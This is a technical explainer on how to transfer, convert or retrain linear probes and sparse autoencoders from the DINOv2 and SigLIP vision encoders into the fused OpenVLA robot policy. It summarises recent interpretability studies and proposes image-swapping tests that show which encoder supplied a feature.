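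They also tried to use a rotation to align the features before projection with those after it, and interpreted the high errors as a limitation of linear alignment. That conclusion is too strong for probes, because a rotation can't stretch or shrink any direction, while a converted probe can correct for stretching and shrinking. Before fitting the rotation, they also averaged over each image's patches and reduced the projected vectors to the encoder's width. Ordinary linear regression from each token to its original patch feature would be a fairer test.

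LLaVA's result is mildly encouraging for OpenVLA, whose projector is also an MLP with more outputs than inputs. But LLaVA's projector has four outputs per input, while OpenVLA's has fewer than two and an extra nonlinear step. SigLIP's features could also survive well and DINOv2's badly, which the total error would not show.

To extend the experiment to two encoders, a researcher would train one network to reconstruct the DINOv2 slice from the projector's output and another to reconstruct the SigLIP slice. Because the two encoders' outputs overlap in information, the researcher would also need to measure how accurately a network can predict DINOv2's output from SigLIP's output alone. A network could reach that accuracy even if the projector had discarded the DINOv2 slice, so only higher accuracy would show that the projector had preserved information from DINOv2.

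### Reading image tokens with a language model's dictionary

Once image tokens enter the language model, they might also become readable in terms of its own concepts. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, using published SAEs that other researchers had trained on text. They connected CLIP to Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model stayed frozen, the SAEs still matched its weights.

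They applied the SAEs to the 256 image tokens at every layer and measured the reconstruction error and the number of active atoms. They also asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three most active atoms matched anything in the image. In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and the active atoms had little to do with the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, which suggests that by that layer the model represents images partly with the same directions it uses for text.

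That depth may be specific to their model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that late alignment doesn't occur in every language model. It also trains the projector with an extra loss that encourages a fit between image tokens and the text SAEs, so a designer can influence where the alignment occurs. In LLaVA-1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that pictures and text about the same ImageNet class tend to activate some of the same SAE features, though it presents this as a preliminary, qualitative result.

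None of this tests a vision encoder's dictionary. Venhoff and colleagues could easily have tested one, because their encoder was frozen and their projector was linear and had more output than input dimensions. A CLIP dictionary would convert exactly at the language model's input unless the trained projector lacks full column rank. Applying the converted dictionary at later layers would have shown through how many layers CLIP's atoms stay readable, and whether they become less readable as the text atoms appear.

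When a model has two encoders, a text dictionary can't show which encoder supplied the information behind an active atom. Fine-tuning the language model, as in OpenVLA, may also make the text SAEs published for that language model less accurate.

### Sparse autoencoders inside OpenVLA

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained SAEs on the layers of several robot policies. On the original OpenVLA, the SAEs captured 87% to 96% of the variance. But when the researchers replaced the features of any layer except the last with the SAE's reconstruction, the robot failed every task.

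They blame the 256 bins from which OpenVLA chooses each of its seven action numbers. If two bins have scores of 5.0 and 4.9, an error of 0.2 in one score can change which bin the model chooses. Choosing an adjacent bin would barely affect the arm, but the bins are separate vocabulary entries, so the new bin can be far from the old one. The model then uses that choice when it generates the remaining numbers, and the resulting movement determines the next camera image. A policy that outputs continuous numbers is less prone to this problem because a small internal error usually changes the movement only slightly.

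Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found much the same thing on LIBERO, with SAEs at four layers of OpenVLA:

| Layer replaced | Variance captured | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.0% |
| 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 34.8% |

In failed attempts, the policy typically output almost no movement. The camera image then stayed the same, so the arm remained stuck. For π0.5, which outputs continuous actions, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

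The bins may not be the whole explanation. At layer 16, only 3.1% of the SAE's atoms were ever active, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance. A few very large components may account for nearly all the variance there, in which case the SAE could miss many smaller signals that the policy depends on. π0.5 also differs from OpenVLA in its encoder, language model and training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the bins.

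OpenVLA-OFT gives a closer comparison because it keeps OpenVLA's encoders and language model but outputs continuous actions. Grant and colleagues report 99.2% success with SAEs inserted in this model, although another comparison in the same paper gives 80%. Unlike OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight steps at once.

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT join DINOv2 and SigLIP in the same way, so if fusion made the features impossible for an SAE to represent, SAEs should fail in both. They fail in OpenVLA but not in OpenVLA-OFT, so the failure is not evidence that concatenation scrambles the two encoders' features. Inserting an old DINOv2 dictionary before OpenVLA's projector may also be a misleading test of the dictionary, because small reconstruction errors could make the robot fail even if the dictionary still describes DINOv2's features well.

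A researcher can avoid most of this problem by changing only the part of the features that the SAE explains. If z is the original sparse code, z′ the edited code and D(z) the SAE's reconstruction, the new features are

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

With no edit, z′ equals z and the features h don't change. Jin and colleagues used this method to switch off single atoms at layer 31 of OpenVLA. Switching off atoms whose activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp, reduced success to an average of 48.8%. Switching off randomly chosen atoms left success at 68.7%, about the same as without any intervention. The edits therefore had specific effects, even though full reconstructions had disabled the same policy.

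### Whether anyone has traced a feature to DINOv2 or SigLIP

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) interpreted individual neurons without using probes or SAEs. Each neuron in a language model's feedforward layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the token's representation. The researchers converted these vectors into scores over the vocabulary and looked for neurons whose top words shared a theme. In OpenVLA, forcing "fast" neurons to be active made the arm move 28% farther on average than forcing "slow" ones. Concepts from the language model can therefore affect a robot's movement, at least in simulation. But the vectors are part of the language model's weights and are the same for every image, so they can't show which encoder supplied a piece of visual information.

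Researchers have also trained linear probes inside VLAs. Using late-layer features, Grant and colleagues identified the type of instruction a policy had received with over 99% accuracy. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained probes on π0.5 to estimate how far a task had progressed. By flagging attempts that fell behind schedule, they distinguished failures from successes fairly well, scoring about 0.79 in simulation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But π0.5 has only one vision encoder, SigLIP, as Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) note in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, so this result doesn't show whether the features of two encoders can be separated after fusion.

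None of these studies appears to apply a dictionary trained on a single vision encoder to a fused policy, or to attribute a feature inside the policy to DINOv2 or SigLIP. The SAEs for OpenVLA were trained on features in its language model, after the projector and attention layers may have mixed information from the two encoders. Grant and colleagues trained theirs on activations related to actions, which can draw on every image token.

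Changing the photograph given to only one encoder, as in the tests of projectors and appended tokens, would show which encoder an atom depends on for those images. This experiment wouldn't require training new SAEs, because Grant and colleagues already have them for all 32 layers of OpenVLA-OFT.

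## Ways to transfer, convert or retrain probes and dictionaries

Suppose a researcher has a DINOv2 probe for cups and wants to use it on OpenVLA. They can apply it directly to the DINOv2 slice if fine-tuning hasn't changed the encoder too much. To look for cups in the projected image tokens or in later layers of the language model, they have to convert the probe or train a new one.

| Where | Method | What it needs | What success shows |
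|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 slice | Old probe or SAE, unchanged | A check for encoder drift | The projector receives the concept from DINOv2 |
| Token or later layer | Old probe with a fitted linear map | Unlabelled images | The old probe's score is linearly readable there |
| Token or later layer | New probe | Labelled images | The concept is linearly readable there |
| Token or later layer | New SAE | Many unlabelled images, and time to interpret the atoms | The features have a sparse description |

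The slice is the best place for a tool that only has to detect cups while the robot works. DINOv2 affects the rest of the model only through its slice, so no later layer can contain more of DINOv2's information than the slice does. But a detector on the slice can't show whether that information reaches the language model.

### Converting a probe with a fitted map

The pseudo-inverse formula works only for a linear projector, and OpenVLA's has two GELU steps. A researcher can estimate a conversion from data instead. This involves running the encoders and projector on unlabelled images, saving each token z with the DINOv2 vector u that went into it, and choosing the matrix A and vector a that minimise

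Σ‖u − (Az + a)‖²

plus a small penalty on large weights. The old probe's score is then w·(Az + a) + b, and an old SAE can take Az + a as its input. A thousand images give 256,000 pairs. For a single probe, it is simpler to predict the score w·u from z, which takes only 4,097 numbers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a fitted linear map to compare two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They mapped a dictionary atom from one model into the other, steered each model with its own version of the atom, and had a third model judge whether the effects were similar. This tests whether the mapped direction has the same function in both models, which a low regression error doesn't establish.

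When both encoders receive the same image, their features overlap, so a fitted map may reconstruct u partly from SigLIP's contribution to the token. To prevent this, the researcher can fit and test the map on mismatched pairs, giving DINOv2 one photograph and SigLIP another chosen at random. SigLIP's features then contain no information about u beyond what the patch's position provides. If the map is accurate on new mismatched pairs, that is strong evidence that the token preserves DINOv2's own features.

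### Training a new probe or dictionary

Training a new linear probe takes little compute once the labels are available. Training an SAE can be manageable too. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports using a single A100 GPU and, for its CLIP patch-token SAEs, two random patches per ImageNet image. But a new SAE has thousands of atoms to interpret, and comparing them with an old DINOv2 dictionary is difficult because many atoms change when only the random seed changes.

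Very large activations inside the language model can also hide how much an SAE misses. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and still miss much of the rest. In Qwen2.5 7B, their SAEs captured 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

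This could explain why an SAE that captured 99.9% of the variance at layer 16 of OpenVLA still made the robot fail every task, though nobody seems to have checked. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the first token reduced the main direction's share from 97% to 3%. Excluding the start-of-sequence token is therefore a sensible first step for OpenVLA, which uses the older Llama 2. It may not be enough for policies built on Qwen2.5, because the share stayed at 99.7% in the 7B version.

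The same direction makes important atoms unreliable. In five of the models, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important atoms had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen atoms. Papadimitriou and colleagues found the opposite for SigLIP 2, where the most active atoms were the most stable. Delisle and Tan fixed most of the problem by removing the main direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction, which raised the share of top-50 atoms with a match in another run to between 73% and 99.5%.

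### Finding which encoder supplied the cup

A new probe that detects a cup in a projected token may be using information from DINOv2, SigLIP or both. Comparing probes on the two slices doesn't show which, because both probes would probably succeed.

The remedy is to give the encoders different images and see which one determines the probe's score. A good pair is two frames from a fixed camera, one with a cup on the table and one taken after somebody has removed it. OpenVLA's six-channel input makes all four combinations easy to run. The scores below are invented, for a token at the cup's position, and a score above zero means "cup":

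| Invented scores | SigLIP gets the cup frame | SigLIP gets the empty frame |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 gets the cup frame | 4 | −1 |
| DINOv2 gets the empty frame | 2 | −3 |

Switching DINOv2's frame changes the score by 2 in both columns, and switching SigLIP's changes it by 5 in both rows. SigLIP therefore accounts for 5 of the 7 points that separate a cup from an empty table. In the two mismatched cases, the probe detects a cup only when SigLIP gets the cup frame. A researcher who recorded only these yes-or-no results would miss DINOv2's contribution.

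Running all four combinations is important. Suppose the score were 4 whenever at least one encoder got the cup frame, and −3 otherwise. Starting from the ordinary cup image, switching either encoder to the empty frame would leave the score at 4, so neither encoder would seem to matter. If the score were 4 only when both encoders got the cup frame, switching either one would lower it by 7 points. The four-way difference used to test projectors is −7 in the first case, 7 in the second, and zero for the scores in the table.

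The result describes only that probe, which may have missed a usable DINOv2 signal in the token if it relies mainly on SigLIP. To look for that signal, a researcher can train two new probes on mismatched tokens, one with labels from DINOv2's photograph and the other with labels from SigLIP's. If the photographs are paired at random, the first probe can predict its labels only from DINOv2's contribution and the patch's position.

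As in the test of projectors, mismatched slices are unlike OpenVLA's training data, so the scores may be misleading. Using two nearly identical frames limits the mismatch. Combining DINOv2's features from one photograph of a cup with SigLIP's from another that has a cup in the same place shows how much the mismatch itself affects the score. For example, if the score falls from 4 to 1, the mismatch alone lowered it by 3 points.

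Swapping whole internal states between runs shows how much harm such mismatches can do. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 96% of the tasks in one part of LIBERO when given an empty instruction. When Grant and colleagues also injected activations recorded during ordinary runs, hoping to restore normal behaviour, the success rate fell to 14.6%.

At the projector's output, a researcher can swap the slice at just one patch. In later layers, attention may bring in information about the cup from neighbouring patches, so the swap has to cover the encoder's whole grid.

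### Universal Sparse Autoencoders

A researcher can also train a dictionary on several separate encoders, rather than on the fused model, to find out which concepts they share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this with patch features from DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own SAE encoder and its own set of atoms, but atoms with the same index are meant to represent the same concept in all three models.

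At each training step, the method picks one model i at random, computes a TopK code Zᵢ from its features, and uses that code to reconstruct the features of every model:

loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖

Here Aⱼ holds model j's features and Dⱼ holds its atoms. An atom lowers the loss most if it helps reconstruct the features of all three models. Training a dictionary of 6,144 atoms took about three days on one GPU.

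More than 1,000 atoms fired about equally often in all three models. An atom could still fire on different patches in each model, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often its activations coincided. When an atom fired for DINOv2, it fired on the same patch for both other models 26.6% of the time; for SigLIP, the figure was 34.4%. The overlap between DINOv2 and SigLIP alone could be higher, since these figures count only patches where the atom also fired for the ImageNet classifier. For the hundred or so atoms that contribute most to the reconstruction, the rate was between 50% and 80%.

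Some atoms fired only for DINOv2, responding to converging perspective lines, tilted views and the top faces of box-shaped objects. These atoms could help identify which encoder information came from. If a probe for converging lines works after OpenVLA's projector, it is more likely to be using information from DINOv2 than a probe for cups would be. It would still be worth training a new probe on SigLIP's slice to check whether the concept is there too, because SigLIP may represent it in a form that the shared dictionary missed.

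A universal dictionary differs too much from a single-encoder dictionary to count as a converted version of it. Only 26% of its DINOv2 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their best match in an SAE trained on DINOv2 alone. The figure for SigLIP was 23%. Random seeds probably account for some of the difference, but this comparison doesn't measure their effect separately.

### SPARC

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, enforce agreement more directly. For each image, their method adds up the encoders' scores for every atom and selects the k atoms with the highest totals. All encoders then have to use these atoms, although each keeps its own activation strengths. The training loss is

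(error from each encoder's own code) + λ × (error from the other encoders' codes)

With λ = 1, the code computed from DINOv2 also has to reconstruct CLIP's features, and vice versa. The main experiment used the large DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders. For each atom, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 inputs that activated it most strongly for each encoder and compared their labels on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for a universal SAE trained on the same data.

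Part of the gap comes from SPARC's design, which forces the encoders to select the same atoms. SPARC still scored 0.73 without the loss for reconstructing other encoders. The universal SAE also seems to have trained badly in this comparison. It explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's features, whereas DINOv2 was the best-reconstructed model in the original experiments by Thasarathan and colleagues.

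Another experiment included DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 among five image encoders. SigLIP 2's code explained 54% of the variance in DINOv2's features, compared with 68% for DINOv2's own code. DINOv2's code explained 50% of the variance in SigLIP 2's features, compared with 65% for SigLIP 2's own code. The 54% probably overstates how much SigLIP 2 alone can explain, because DINOv2 helped select the active atoms in SigLIP 2's code. When each encoder selected its own atoms, the figure was 26%.

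SPARC uses one vector per image, so these results don't show how much the encoders' patch features overlap. However, it takes much less compute to train. With saved features, training on three encoders took under 25 minutes on an H100 GPU.

### One dictionary for the joined vector

A simpler option for OpenVLA is to train an ordinary SAE on the joined vector (u, v). Each atom then has a DINOv2 part and a SigLIP part, d = (d_D, d_S), and SigLIP's share of the atom's weight is

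‖d_S‖ / (‖d_D‖ + ‖d_S‖)

A share near 0 suggests a DINOv2 concept, and a share near 1 suggests a SigLIP concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "crosscoder" for a dictionary that covers several layers or models in this way. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) applies a crosscoder to separate slices of a language model's hidden state and assigns each atom to the slice where its weight is largest.

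The two slices need similar scales before training. If SigLIP's features have ten times the variance of DINOv2's, the SAE can reduce its error most by fitting SigLIP's features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalised each layer separately. The difference in width matters less, because with equal variance per coordinate, a vector with 1,152 coordinates is only about 6% longer than one with 1,024. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for width in its version of the share.

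The sparsity rule affects how many atoms belong to only one encoder. Suppose a patch activates a DINOv2 concept and a SigLIP concept, each of strength 1. If the penalty depends on the length of an atom's whole vector, it is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for one combined atom and 2 for two separate atoms, which favours merging concepts that often occur together. If the penalty adds the lengths of the vector's two encoder parts, it is 2 either way. TopK also favours merging, because a combined atom takes up only one of the k places.

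Delisle and Tan tested these rules on joined vectors from two layers of a language model. TopK and the whole-vector penalty produced no atoms exclusive to one layer. The summed penalty produced some, but at a useful sparsity (about 63 active atoms), only 0.02% of atoms were exclusive to one layer and 1.07% to the other. DINOv2 and SigLIP probably have less in common than two layers of the same network, so they might give more exclusive atoms.

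A summed penalty can also make atoms falsely appear to belong to only one encoder. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model before and after chat training and found that the penalty could shrink one model's part of an atom to zero even though both models represented the concept. In other cases, different atoms represented the same concept in the other model. Selecting the most active atoms across a batch (BatchTopK) largely avoided both problems. In OpenVLA, a researcher could check a supposed DINOv2-only atom by training a probe on SigLIP's slice to predict when the atom is active.

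Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary in advance into atoms for one model, atoms for the other and shared atoms. This guarantees exclusive atoms. On artificial data, it recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive atoms in ordinary crosscoders tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret.

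For an individual patch, the SAE's encoder weights give a more direct answer than an atom's share. Before TopK, the atom's score is

e_D·u + e_S·v + c

where e_D and e_S are its encoder weights for the two slices. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each encoder contributed to the score without swapping any images. This split isn't possible for an SAE trained on projected tokens, so finding the source of its atoms requires the swapping test.

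### A test sequence for OpenVLA

The tests should start with the individual encoder slices, where failures are easiest to explain. After checking for encoder drift, the researcher applies the old probe to the DINOv2 slice and trains a new probe on each encoder's slice. If the new probe on the SigLIP slice also detects cups, later results for cups will need the swapping test.

The next step is to apply the converted probe to the projected tokens. Its accuracy is hard to interpret without a ceiling and a floor measured on the same images. A new linear probe trained on the tokens gives the ceiling, and one trained with shuffled labels gives the floor. For example, if the new probe is 88% accurate, the shuffled-label probe 50% and the converted probe 85% (invented numbers), the converted probe keeps (85 − 50)/(88 − 50), or 92%, of the new probe's gain over chance.

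Probe baselines are easy to get wrong with robot data. Frames from one episode are nearly identical, so training and test sets should contain different episodes, and the researcher should compute the shuffled-label baseline by shuffling labels between episodes, not between patches. Another useful baseline is a probe that receives only the patch's row and column. It might predict depth quite well, because patches near the bottom of the image are often closer to the camera.

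The researcher then repeats the comparison at a later layer, such as layer 16, fitting a new map and new probes there. The same swapped photographs show whether the score still depends on DINOv2 after attention has mixed the tokens.

None of these results shows that the policy uses the concept. Grant and colleagues check their linear probes for robot actions by removing the probe's direction from the features. For a probe r at layer 16, with r̂ its direction scaled to length 1, this gives

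h′ = h − (r̂·(h − h̄)) r̂

where h̄ is the average feature vector. Subtracting the average first avoids the unfamiliar inputs that masking with zeros can cause. The control is to remove random directions along which the features vary about as much. Because OpenVLA's choice of action bins is so sensitive to small errors, it is best to compare the bins' scores on recorded frames before running the robot. If nothing changes, the policy may still use cup information from other directions, so the researcher should train another probe after the removal to see whether cups are still readable.

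The table lists what each outcome at the projected tokens would support, if it held across many pairs of photographs:

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A coordinate changes with DINOv2's photograph but never with SigLIP's | That coordinate is traceable to DINOv2 |
| A map fitted on mismatched pairs reconstructs the DINOv2 slice accurately | DINOv2's features are recoverable |
| On mismatched pairs, only the converted cup probe is accurate | The cup score is recoverable, but perhaps not the whole slice |
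| The four-way difference is close to zero in every coordinate | The projector is approximately additive for those images |
| A new probe beats the shuffled one on ordinary images | The concept is readable, but its source is unknown |
| Removing the probe's direction changes actions more than removing random ones | The policy uses that direction, which may combine both encoders |

If a linear map fails on mismatched pairs, DINOv2's features may still be recoverable, because the tokens may contain them in a nonlinear form. The researcher should then train a small neural network on the same pairs. If the network succeeds, the old probe can still work on the network's reconstruction of u, even though no linear conversion exists.
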